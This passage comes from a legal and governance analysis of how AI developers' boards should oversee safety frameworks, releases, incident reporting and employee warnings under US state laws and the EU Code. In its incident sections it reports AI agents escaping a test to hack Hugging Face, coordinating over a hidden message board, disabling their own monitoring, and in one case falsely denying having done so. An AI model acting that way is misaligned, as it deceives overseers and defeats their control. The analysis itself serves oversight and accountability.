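| Review the framework yearly | § 22757.12(b)(1) | § 10(b)(1) | Review memo, even if nothing changes | After the review |
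| Publish a material change, with a justification, within 30 days | § 22757.12(b)(2) | § 10(b)(2) | Marked-up text, reasons, draft justification | Before the change takes effect |
| Publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model | § 22757.12(c) | § 10(c) | Statement of compliance or deviation | Before release |
| Send the state internal-use risk summaries | § 22757.12(d) | § 10(e) | The summary as sent | After sending |
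| Make no materially false or misleading statement | § 22757.12(e) | § 10(f) | Major safety claims, with the evidence for each | Before publication |
| Pass an independent audit | None | § 10(d) | The full, unredacted report | The day the company receives it |

#### Changes and yearly reviews

Neither act defines a "material" change, and neither requires notice before one takes effect. A company could loosen a safeguard on March 1, release a model on March 5 and publish the new text on March 30. The Attorney General might then argue that the previously published text still governed the release. A board can avoid that dispute by requiring the company to publish any change before it takes effect.

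Besides the marked-up text, the paper should state whether the company is already doing something that the current version forbids. If it is, the revision doesn't undo the violation, and directors who approve it without asking may look as if they were helping to hide one. Directors should also compare the draft justification with the reasons managers gave them in private. If the minutes refer to a competitor's launch and the published justification mentions only clearer wording, the company has created evidence that it misled the public.

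A framework published on January 1, 2026, is due for its first yearly review around the end of 2026. The company doesn't have to publish the review, so the memo to directors may be the best evidence that it took place. The memo should list the changes managers treated as immaterial during the year and the model updates they thought too small to need a transparency report.

#### Releases

The basic part of a transparency report gives the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. A covered developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under the framework. It can put all of this in a system card, the technical document developers usually publish with a new model. Illinois also requires the summaries in machine-readable form.

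To monitor compliance, directors need a short statement from a named officer rather than a whole system card. The statement should list each framework commitment the model triggers, with evidence that the company has met it, has departed from it, or is relying on a disputed reading of it. It should also include any serious objections from staff. Directors need the statement before release, because afterwards they can investigate a departure from the framework but can no longer prevent it.

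The company may redact text to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but it must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years. The directors' copy should have no redactions unless another law, such as one on national security, requires them.

#### Internal use

A company needs no transparency report for a model it keeps for itself, because both acts define deployment as making a model available to third parties. Instead, it sends the state a confidential internal-use risk summary. Subject 4 of the framework still applies once the company uses such a model extensively, so directors should get the statement of compliance before extensive internal use begins too.

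Directors can receive the summary after the company sends it, but they should get the document itself. Government inspectors knew about sanitation problems at Blue Bell that the directors had never heard of, and an AI developer's board should know at least as much about the company's models as the state does.

The duty covers a summary of "any assessment" of risk from internal use, so a company that assessed nothing might argue that it had nothing to send. If a quarter passes without a summary, directors should ask why. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it used internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Subject 10 covers this kind of risk, and directors should expect to find it in the next summary. California lets a developer choose a different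 reasonable schedule by writing to the Office of Emergency Services, while Illinois requires the agency's agreement. Directors should see any proposal to report less often before the company submits it.

#### Public statements

The ban on misleading statements covers what a company says about catastrophic risk, its management of that risk, and its compliance with its framework. A blog post or an executive's interview can violate the ban, as can an official filing. A statement is exempt if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. A record of the evidence the company had at the time would support that defense, and directors should see the evidence for the most prominent claims.

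California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, under its Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its experiments were under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single the company out over a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI has published detailed technical and independent reports.

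The difference between 80 and 27 is evidence of a false statement only if OpenAI presented 27 as the complete count or let people believe it was. But a board would want to know about such a difference before an attorney general did. Each quarter, managers could tell directors how many such events they have counted, how many they have reported to any authority and how many they have made public, and explain any gaps.

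### When someone alleges a breach

In February 2026, about a month after SB 53 took effect, the watchdog group the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its framework by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) covers both sides of the dispute. OpenAI had classified the model as "high" risk for cybersecurity, the first to reach that level. Its framework requires special safeguards for such models, meant to stop an AI from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

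OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk occurs together with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, and it believed the model lacked that ability. It acknowledged that the wording was "ambiguous" and had explained its reading in the safety report released with the model. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive test for this ability and relied on proxy tests and expert judgment. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified unclear rules before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the text did not look ambiguous to him. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

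A company that relies on a disputed interpretation of its framework takes a legal risk, whoever is right about the wording. The good-faith exception applies only to misleading statements. Section 22757.15 has no such exception for failing to follow the framework, so an honest misreading could still lead to a penalty, though the amount depends on severity. The compliance statement should quote the disputed sentence, set out the interpretation managers rejected, and describe how strong the evidence of limited autonomy is. Directors could then ask for the framework to be revised before the release.

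The Midas Project also alleged in September that OpenAI released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). A checklist of the documents due with each release would have shown directors whether any were missing.

Most departures are less serious. In October 2024, when its policy was still voluntary, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days late and left some basic techniques out of other evaluations. It judged the risk minimal and extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. If that deadline were in a legally required framework today, missing it would be a violation and extending the interval would probably be a material change. A three-day delay doesn't justify a special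 board meeting, but a quarterly list of all departures would show directors whether the company usually responds by relaxing the rule.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois will require an annual audit from 2028. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier-model safety. The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment cannot depend on the result. The act does not limit how many years the same auditor may serve, and it is unclear whether the rule on financial interests would stop an auditor from also selling the company consulting services.

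The act lets the developer choose its auditor. At companies listed in the United States, the audit committee hires the financial auditor. An AI developer should do the same, because the auditor will be judging managers' work. Directors should also approve any other paid work the auditor does for the company.

The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents. The company may impose security measures, such as restricting note-taking or making the auditor read documents on company premises. Directors should know which restrictions managers imposed, because an auditor who could not take notes on the main safety tests has probably checked them less thoroughly.

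The audit report must state whether the company substantially complied, describe any material deviations and their rationale, and recommend improvements. It must also assess internal controls in detail, including whether the company has named responsible senior people and given them real power. The auditor must list the staff who worked on the audit, disclose conflicts of interest, and explain the methods and information used, and the lead auditor must sign the report. The assessment of controls is the most useful part for directors, because a company may comply in one year by luck but will probably break its framework eventually if the responsible officer cannot delay a release.

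The audit covers only Section 10 of the act, which contains the rules on the framework, transparency reports and internal-use summaries, and the ban on misleading statements. The rules on incident reports and whistleblowers are in other sections, so a company that reports incidents late could still get a clean audit unless its framework promises prompt reports. Directors can ask the auditor to examine those subjects too.

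Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the copy to the state agency and the Attorney General. A board that meets quarterly may have no meeting in that period, so the company should schedule one as soon as it knows the delivery date. Directors need to see the draft summary and managers' written response to each finding. The ban on misleading statements also applies to the summary.

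An audit also creates a risk for directors. If they receive a report of a material deviation and do nothing, a shareholder can call the report a red flag and bring a second-prong claim. The 2026 Boeing ruling suggests that directors need not have solved the problem, but should have kept working on it. A list of open findings, with an owner and a date for each, would be good evidence that they did.

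### California's new rules for auditors

California has no audit requirement, but Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on September 9, 2026, that will affect whom developers hire. SB 813 (text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) creates "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risk. The state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating these organizations and procedures for withdrawing the designation by January 1, 2028. In setting the criteria, it must consider whether an applicant's operations and management are independent of the companies it assesses. The organizations may charge market rates, but not fees that depend on the outcome.

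AB 1405 creates a state registry for auditors who assess whether AI systems comply with state law, with standards for the auditors' independence, transparency and integrity, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

SB 813 does not require developers to hire a verifier. In a lawsuit claiming that an AI system caused harm, an audit that met a recognized standard will be relevant but not conclusive (§ 8898.4(b)). In an oversight suit, the claim is that directors failed to monitor the company, so this provision may not apply. Delaware judges already treat outside auditors as some evidence of a monitoring system. Once the criteria appear, managers should recommend to directors whether to hire a verifier, giving reasons if they advise against it. A developer that also operates in Illinois could look for one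 firm that meets both states' requirements.

These arrangements may become mandatory. On November 18, 2026, Newsom released recommendations that the state set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and release. If legislators adopt them, a covered developer will no longer be able to choose an undemanding framework. The yearly review should show directors how far the developer's current framework falls short of the proposals.

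### Anthropic's revision of February 2026

Anthropic has published a Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023. Earlier versions committed the company to safeguards that would keep the risk from its models acceptably low whatever its competitors did, which meant pausing if the safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0, effective February 24, 2026, dropped that commitment. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and does not commit Anthropic to following those recommendations if other developers do not.

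Anthropic reasoned that if careful developers pause while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the world may end up less safe. It acknowledged that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported similar reasoning from an executive and quoted a board member who favored flexible responses over a binary trigger. Some conditional commitments remain, such as delaying a highly capable model as needed if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one and cannot make a strong case that the model is safe.

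Anthropic published the new policy with a changelog and an explanation of the rewrite. Its website has marked-up comparisons for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 3.0, which the company calls a comprehensive rewrite. Changes are proposed by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of implementing the policy. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose Anthropic's directors. According to *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*, that rule dates from the first version.

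Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic announced that its separate Frontier Compliance Framework would serve as its framework under the statute and that its scaling policy would remain voluntary. On that basis, the February change to the scaling policy did not trigger the 30-day rule, although Anthropic published enough that it would probably have satisfied the rule.

The Attorney General could argue that Anthropic's scaling policy also counts as a framework, since the act defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which describes the policy fairly well. Anthropic has the better argument, because it designated a different document as its framework and its scaling policy uses "catastrophic risk" in a different sense, for the most extreme harms. Even so, the ban on misleading statements covers any claim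 a developer makes about managing catastrophic risk, including in a voluntary policy.

A board paper on a change of this kind would have had to show:

- each old commitment beside its replacement, because a marked-up copy of a complete rewrite is nearly unreadable
- which current or planned models the old version might have delayed
- the evidence about competitors' safeguards, since the argument for the change depended on it
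- the Trust's advice, and any disagreement with it
- whether the Frontier Compliance Framework, or any public description of the old commitments, needed correcting

The affected models might have been the hardest of these to assess. On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out confidently was becoming "increasingly difficult." Anthropic did not give this as a reason for the change, but directors deciding whether to replace a rule need to know how close the company is to triggering it.

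### Should directors approve revisions or only receive them?

Delaware law does not require a board to approve a framework, and regular reports about it would probably defeat a first-prong claim. But if the board considers a revision and votes on it, the business judgment rule can protect that decision, unless the revision is a way of breaking the law. Board approval also forces managers to explain a change before they make it.

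Directors are seldom experts in testing AI models, but they can ask experts, and boards exist to make decisions such as whether to accept more risk in exchange for speed. The number of revisions is a bigger problem. A later edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions between April and July 2026. A board that voted on every edit might soon be signing papers without reading them, as Kandi's audit committee appeared to do.

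Directors should probably approve changes to thresholds, safeguards, the conditions for releasing or pausing a model, and the board's own role, and receive a quarterly list of all other changes. Version 3.3 of Anthropic's policy, which revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, would need a vote under this rule, but its minor changes of terminology would not. Version 3.1 is a harder case. Anthropic described it as a clarification that did not significantly change the policy. The earlier text could have meant that a model crosses the threshold for AI research by doubling either researchers' productivity or overall AI progress. Anthropic specified overall progress, which is probably harder to double, so anyone who had read the old text to mean productivity would think the threshold had risen. The general counsel should therefore record why each change on the list did not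 need a vote, so that directors can disagree.

A board that voted on every model release would be doing managers' work, usually in a hurry. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve periodic risk reports and then promptly share them with the board and the Trust. If a decision to proceed depends largely on the argument that competitors' models already pose similar risks, the board and the Trust must themselves approve the report. Other developers could reasonably copy that exception and add a board vote whenever managers want to release a model that departs from the framework or complies with it only under a disputed interpretation.

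## When should the board hear of a safety incident?

Managers can plan when directors will see a revised framework or a release paper, but not when an incident will happen. The laws give developers between 24 hours and 15 days to report an incident to the authorities but set no deadline for telling the board. They also define a reportable incident so narrowly that a board relying on the same definition might not have heard about the most serious failures at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026.

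### What developers must report

The California Legislature defined a critical safety incident (§ 22757.11(d)) as any of four events, and New York and Illinois adopted the same definition:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
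4. A frontier model uses deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Three of the four events require actual harm. If a foreign government copied the weights of a company's most capable model, the company would not have to file an incident report until the theft led to death or injury. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident, so the second event seems to require harm on that scale. Losses to shareholders do not count toward the $1 billion.

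Legislators chose this narrow wording. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, one amendment to the bill limited certain kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm." The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that a company need not tell the Office of Emergency Services about a specific and substantial danger to the public, even if the danger comes from a catastrophic risk.

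Only the deception event can warn the state before anyone is hurt, and the developer has to judge whether each of its conditions is met. For example, a model that openly switches off a monitor may not have deceived anyone. The acts also don't specify how to measure a material increase in catastrophic risk, so managers should decide in advance what evidence would persuade them that one has occurred.

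### What starts each clock

| Regime | Event | Deadline | What starts the clock | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Discovering the incident | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, from January 1, 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Determining that an incident has occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it has | The new office in the Department of Financial Services |
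| Illinois, from January 1, 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General |
| All three states | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | Discovering that risk | A suitable authority, such as the police |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Becoming aware of the model's involvement | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
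| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights and cyberattacks | 5 days | The same | The same |
| EU Code of Practice | Death | 10 days | The same | The same |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days | The same | The same |

California's law is the vaguest about when the reporting period starts. A company might discover an incident when it learns what happened, or only when it realizes that the event meets the definition. If its lawyers take ten days to decide that it does, the company has either five days left to report or the full fifteen. Illinois avoids most of this problem by starting the period when the company has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident occurred.

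The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has two triggers for the deadline in § 1422(3), joined by "or". The safe course is to count from whichever comes first. A developer might argue that it can choose the later one, but that reading would let it postpone the deadline by postponing its decision, and the words about a reasonable belief would have no effect.

None of the acts specifies whose knowledge counts. A company learns things through its employees, so a court could count the deadline from when the engineer on duty knew the relevant facts. If that was 6 p.m. on a Friday, the New York and Illinois reports would be due at 6 p.m. on Monday, and a general counsel who first read the incident log on Tuesday would have missed both deadlines.

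The state reports need little more than the date, a plain description of the event and the reasons it qualifies, and the company may amend them later. The company therefore spends most of the time deciding whether to file.

The European deadlines come from Commitment 9 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code of Practice for the most advanced models. They start when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, which may be well after the event. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. Until the incident is resolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks, and it must send a final report within 60 days of the resolution. It must keep its records for at least five years. Companies that have not signed the Code must still report serious incidents without undue delay under the AI Act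 itself.

### Applying the definitions to the events of 2026

#### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability when agents running on them got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. California said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

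That fits the statute. No one reported injuries or damage anywhere near $1 billion. The closest argument is that the agents deceived OpenAI, since they worked together on what Fortune (2026) called a secret messaging board. The exception for tests may not help OpenAI, because it was measuring hacking ability and not trying to provoke an escape from its own controls. But using a hidden channel does not clearly count as deceiving the developer, and the event would also have to demonstrate a material increase in catastrophic risk.

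Critics have mostly objected to the law rather than to the state's reading of it. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, said Newsom should have signed an earlier, broader bill instead of vetoing it. In August, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that OpenAI had asked the state to strengthen SB 53. The state's November suit against OpenAI relies on other laws.

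OpenAI probably had to report the incident in Europe, because it has signed the Code, which gives a company five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI might object that one of the models was a research prototype it never meant to release, but the Code covers a model's whole life cycle, and the agents also used GPT-5.6 Sol. Reports under the Code are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI filed one.

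In a statement first published on July 21, OpenAI (2026) said that its board-level Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the review and receiving regular briefings on new infrastructure controls. The company did not say when the committee first heard of the break-in, or whether it had heard of the earlier warnings.

OpenAI had at least two early signals of the Hugging Face breach. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that in late May an internal team noticed models under test exploiting a flaw to reach the open internet. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised another alert, which led staff to agents that were using an improvised message board to move around the network. The staff on call decided not to stop the evaluation. OpenAI later acknowledged that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response."

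#### OpenAI's monitoring cases

In October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought the behavior might be benign over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

These cases did far less damage than the break-in but come closer to California's definition, because both agents interfered with monitoring, apparently outside any test designed to make them do so. An agent that misread its instructions probably did not use deception. The agent that lied is a harder case. OpenAI could argue that the agent lied only afterward and so did not use the lie to subvert the monitoring, but a false denial can also keep monitoring weak for longer. OpenAI could also argue that neither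 case showed a material increase in catastrophic risk, but that would be hard to establish for behavior the company cannot explain.

It is therefore uncertain whether California law required a filing, and I know of no public dispute about it. State law exempts incident reports from public records requests, so OpenAI may have filed one confidentially. OpenAI does not appear to have said what it told its directors, or when.

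The Code probably did not require a report if the agents caused no security breach or measurable harm. A similar gap appeared after OpenAI agents filled a dormant wiki with their own posts. OpenAI said that the AI community had no clear standard for reporting misalignment, or behavior that departs from the developer's intent. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* argued that OpenAI had signed such a standard, the Code, but acknowledged that the wiki incident did not fit neatly into any of its categories. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the American transparency laws would not cover these events either.

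#### Anthropic's four cases

Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that the models had recklessly discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but found no attempt at concealment.

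On those findings, California required no report, because there was no deception of the developer and no harm on the scale the act requires. But the company that would have had to file made the finding about concealment itself, as will nearly always be the case, so directors should ask what evidence supports it. The Code is more likely to have required a report within five days, depending on whether the breaches were "serious". As with OpenAI, any such report would be confidential. Anthropic does not appear to have disclosed when its directors first heard of the incidents.

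### Why the board's own threshold should be lower

Under a rule that directors see every incident report filed in California, OpenAI and Anthropic could both have sent directors nothing about these break-ins. The state's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges more than 80 losses of control, but on the state's reading of SB 53, probably few, if any, of them required a filing.

The most useful information often comes from events that do no harm. Blue Bell's positive listeria tests were warnings of this kind, and its directors never heard of them. At OpenAI, many of the key events leading to the break-in took place in the week of July 7, about six weeks after the late May alert and ten days after the June 27 alert. A director who heard of either alert might have asked who had decided to let the testing continue, and why. That might not have prevented the break-in, but someone more senior than the staff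 on call would have had to defend the decision.

Governance Intelligence quotes Steven Wolfe-Pereira, who heads an AI governance network called Alpha, as calling these failures of governance and "not just technical missteps." That is a fair description of the decision on June 27, but I think it goes too far for the whole incident, since the agents exploited a previously unknown software flaw.

Directors may also learn about an incident from outsiders. Hugging Face announced the intrusion the week before OpenAI said its models were responsible. Members of the public can report a suspected critical safety incident to the state, so an agency may ask about an event that the company decided not to report.

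Delaware law probably does not require a board to hear about near misses. Under the General Motors decision, a reporting rule that leaves out one kind of warning still counts as one. The greater legal danger is that a rule limited to filed incidents might produce no reports for years, leaving minutes that, like Blue Bell's, show no board discussion of safety.

The committee chair should therefore hear promptly about any of these events:

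- an event that might meet a state definition or fall into one of the Code's categories, even if managers expect to decide that it does not
- a model reaching a system outside its test environment without permission
- a model disabling, evading or lying to its monitors, unless a test was designed to provoke this
- unauthorized access to model weights, whether or not harm follows
- a death or serious injury to which a model may have contributed
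- a decision to continue a test, or to keep a model in use, after any of these events

The final item would have covered the June 27 decision. Less serious events can go into the quarterly incident count, which should include near misses. The Code defines these as situations in which a serious incident could have happened but did not.

### An escalation protocol

An AI developer could use the 24-hour limit that Boeing's reformed board adopted for incident reports, counted from when any employee recognizes a listed event.

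| When | Step | Who |
|---|---|---|
| At once | Contain the event, open a record and alert the legal team | Staff on call |
| Within 12 hours | Classify the event provisionally and calculate every filing deadline | Chief risk officer and general counsel |
| Within 24 hours | Send a first note to the committee chair | General counsel |
| Before the earliest deadline | File a report, or sign a decision not to file, and send the chair a copy | General counsel |
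| Next committee meeting, or a special one | Review the event, the filing decision and the repairs | Committee |

If someone is in imminent danger, the company should call the authorities first and write to the chair afterward.

#### Classifying the event

Under Measure 8.1 of the Code, the executives who run research or product development can also manage the response to serious incidents. It makes sense for them to stop a test that has gone wrong, because they know the systems, but they are poorly placed to decide whether to report it, since the report would be about their own work. The Code also calls for at least one executive who monitors risk without running the business that creates it. That executive, often a chief risk officer, should classify the incident with the general counsel.

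Staff on call should have the authority to stop a test themselves, but not to decide alone that an event on the list needs no further attention. They also need to know where to send their concerns. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI introduced a new internal process for reporting safety issues.

The record should show when the first employee learned the facts, when the company connected its model to the event, and when it reached a conclusion, because a different deadline could run from each of these times.

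A company should think carefully before putting this timetable in its published framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, has sections on detecting, triaging, investigating and externally reporting incidents. If a company promises in its framework to classify every event within 12 hours, it could break California law by taking 13, even if the event turns out not to be reportable. The detailed times belong in an internal policy, and the framework can describe the process in terms the company is sure to meet.

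#### The first note

The general counsel should write directly to the chair, with a copy to the chief executive, and should not need the chief executive's approval. The chair then forwards the note to the rest of the committee. The company should name a second director to receive the note if the chair is unreachable.

One page is enough. It should cover:

- what happened, when, and how the company found out
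- which model was involved, and whether customers are using it
- whether the event is still going on, and what the company has stopped or kept running
- any harm so far, and who outside the company knows
- the provisional classification, the main argument against it, and each filing deadline
- what managers don't yet know, and when they will write again

The note should leave out technical details that would help an attacker. It should also avoid confident explanations, because early accounts are often wrong. If directors are told on the first day that a harmless error caused the incident, they may be less likely to ask questions later.

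#### Deciding not to file

Most events on the list will not lead to a state filing, so the record of filing decisions matters more than the reports filed. The general counsel should sign a short memo that applies each part of the relevant definitions to the facts, gives the strongest argument for filing, names anyone who disagreed, and identifies what new fact would change the decision. For the OpenAI agent that lied about the monitoring, the memo would have to explain why the false denial was not a deceptive technique and how the company ruled out a material increase in catastrophic risk.

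Someone who did not take part in the decision should check it. For most events, that could be another lawyer at the company. If the deception event is in doubt, the company should ask outside counsel and an independent technical expert, and the chair should see the memo before the deadline passes. The chair does not have to approve it, but a question from the chair is much more useful on the second day than at a meeting two months later.

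A company in real doubt about whether an event qualifies as a reportable incident should usually file. State law keeps incident reports out of public records, and the company can amend them. The main drawback is that a state report must explain why the event qualifies, and a plaintiff might treat that explanation as an admission if the report came to light. The Code provides that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but California's act has no such provision. The company could state in the report that it is filing as a precaution and believes the definition may not apply.

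Each memo should include a date for reviewing the decision, because new findings may create a new deadline. For example, investigators might learn in week three that a model misled its monitors.

#### The next meeting

At each regular meeting, the committee should review every event since the previous meeting, including those that led to no filing. Managers should explain each event's cause, the repairs still outstanding, and whether the event contradicts anything in the framework, a public statement or the latest internal-use risk summary. Each repair needs an owner and a deadline. The chair should call a special meeting if an event is still going on, if outsiders have suffered serious harm, or if managers want to resume the activity that caused it before the next regular meeting.

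The committee should also approve the scope of any outside investigation. Fortune reported that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organizations, to analyze only the events of July 7 to 13. Their 91-page analysis is valuable, but that period excludes the May and June warnings. Directors who wanted to know why nobody had stopped the tests would have needed a wider review.

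For incidents under the Code, the committee can receive the company's four-weekly updates and final report when the company files them. Directors would then see the same account as the regulator, and managers would not have to write a second one.

### Too many reports, or too much management

A low threshold might overwhelm the chair. California alleges more than 80 losses of control. If all of them had happened in one year and each had required a note, the chair would have received about three notes every two weeks. Singer and colleagues expect incidents to become more frequent as AI improves. People who receive frequent alarming messages tend to stop reading them closely, and a chair who has left warnings unread is in a worse position than one who never received them.

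I think this is a good reason to adjust the list every year, but not to wait for filed incidents. Managers can put related events into one note, much as the Code lets companies combine similar incidents in one report. If the notes still come every few days, the directors need to know, because the frequency suggests that the company's containment isn't working. In the second Boeing suit, the volume of reports that directors received did not count against them.

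The other objection is that directors will start running the response. A chair who hears of an incident on its first day may want to direct the engineers, draft the public statement or choose which models to shut down, and managers may wait for the chair's opinion when they should be acting. The protocol limits this by giving the chair only information and the power to ask questions, call a meeting and hire outside experts. Managers keep control of the response and the filing. They should not need a director's permission to stop a test, and they should not wait for a chair who cannot be reached.

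A middle option is to tell the chair at once only about events that managers consider serious. That would cut the number of notes, but managers would again choose what to send, which was the weakness in the arrangements at Blue Bell and Boeing. The staff who let OpenAI's evaluation continue on June 27 presumably did not think the alert was serious enough to stop it. A list of reportable events, written in advance, takes that judgment away from people under pressure to finish a test.

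## What must directors be told about employees' warnings?

The incident protocol works only if managers recognize an event and report it. When they don't, an employee may be the only person who can warn the board. Employees' warnings are the only subject on which California and Illinois require a company to give information to its own directors.

Section 1107.1(e) of California's Labor Code, which the California Legislature added through SB 53, requires a covered developer to:

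1. provide a reasonable internal process through which certain employees can report anonymously
2. update the person who reported every month on the investigation and on what the company has done
3. share the disclosures and the company's responses with its officers and directors at least once each quarter

The third duty does not apply to an officer or director whom the employee has accused of wrongdoing. The Illinois General Assembly copied all of this into section 20(e) of its act.

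The New York State Senate's article (§§ 1420 to 1429) does not require anyone to pass employees' warnings to directors. The original RAISE Act protected employees, contractors and officers from retaliation, but the amended version dropped that section, as Cooley notes. New York's general whistleblower statute still applies.

California's rule has been in force since January 1, 2026, so directors of a covered developer should by now have seen any disclosures from the first three quarters of the year. If employees made reports and none appear in the board papers, a shareholder could allege both that the company violated the statute and that the board was missing information.

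Under the quarterly rule, a company could share reports on January 1 and then not until June 30, so a warning made on January 2 could take almost six months to reach directors. Directors should therefore set a fixed date in each quarter. A report about an event on the incident list should go to the committee chair within 24 hours, the same deadline as for any other report of such an event. The statute refers to "directors", not a committee, so it is safer to send the papers to the whole board even if one committee studies them.

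In California, the fine for breaking the rule is small because the $1 million penalty applies to a different chapter of SB 53. The Institute for Law & AI puts the maximum fine for violating the whistleblower provisions at $10,000. In Illinois, the rule is in the same act as the penalty clause, which covers failing to "transmit" a required document. The Attorney General could argue that this includes documents owed to directors, though it is unclear whether legislators had them in mind.

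### Who can report, and what

A covered employee is responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. California's Labor Code defines those incidents a little more widely than the rest of SB 53 does, because it counts a theft of model weights even if the only harm is property loss. The Institute points out that this definition could cover everyone who works on information security. A narrow reading would cover only safety team members who deal with catastrophic risk, and a court may have to choose between the two readings.

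Covered employees can use the channel to report a specific and substantial danger to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. They need only good faith to use it, but a retaliation claim under § 1107.1 requires "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger or violation exists. An employee could therefore use the channel properly, lose anonymity, and have no remedy under that section for retaliation.

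Where the section does apply, if an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. The court can award legal fees and order temporary relief, which stays in force during an appeal. Illinois's section 20 contains none of these terms.

Other employees in California rely on § 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which protects anyone who reports a suspected violation of law to the government or to a colleague with authority to investigate. If a manager skips a test that the company's framework requires, that breaks SB 53, so § 1102.5 protects an engineer on a product team who reports it. If the engineer instead thinks the test is too weak to detect a dangerous model, there may be no violation to report.

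Illinois protects more people. Its amended Whistleblower Act covers any employee who in good faith tells a supervisor, officer or board member about a violation or about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The Act sets no minimum number of deaths for such a danger. An Illinois engineer could write directly to a director about the weak test. Directors should know in advance to send such a letter to whoever runs the channel, unless it accuses that person, and not to make inquiries of their own.

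### The criticism that the protection is narrow

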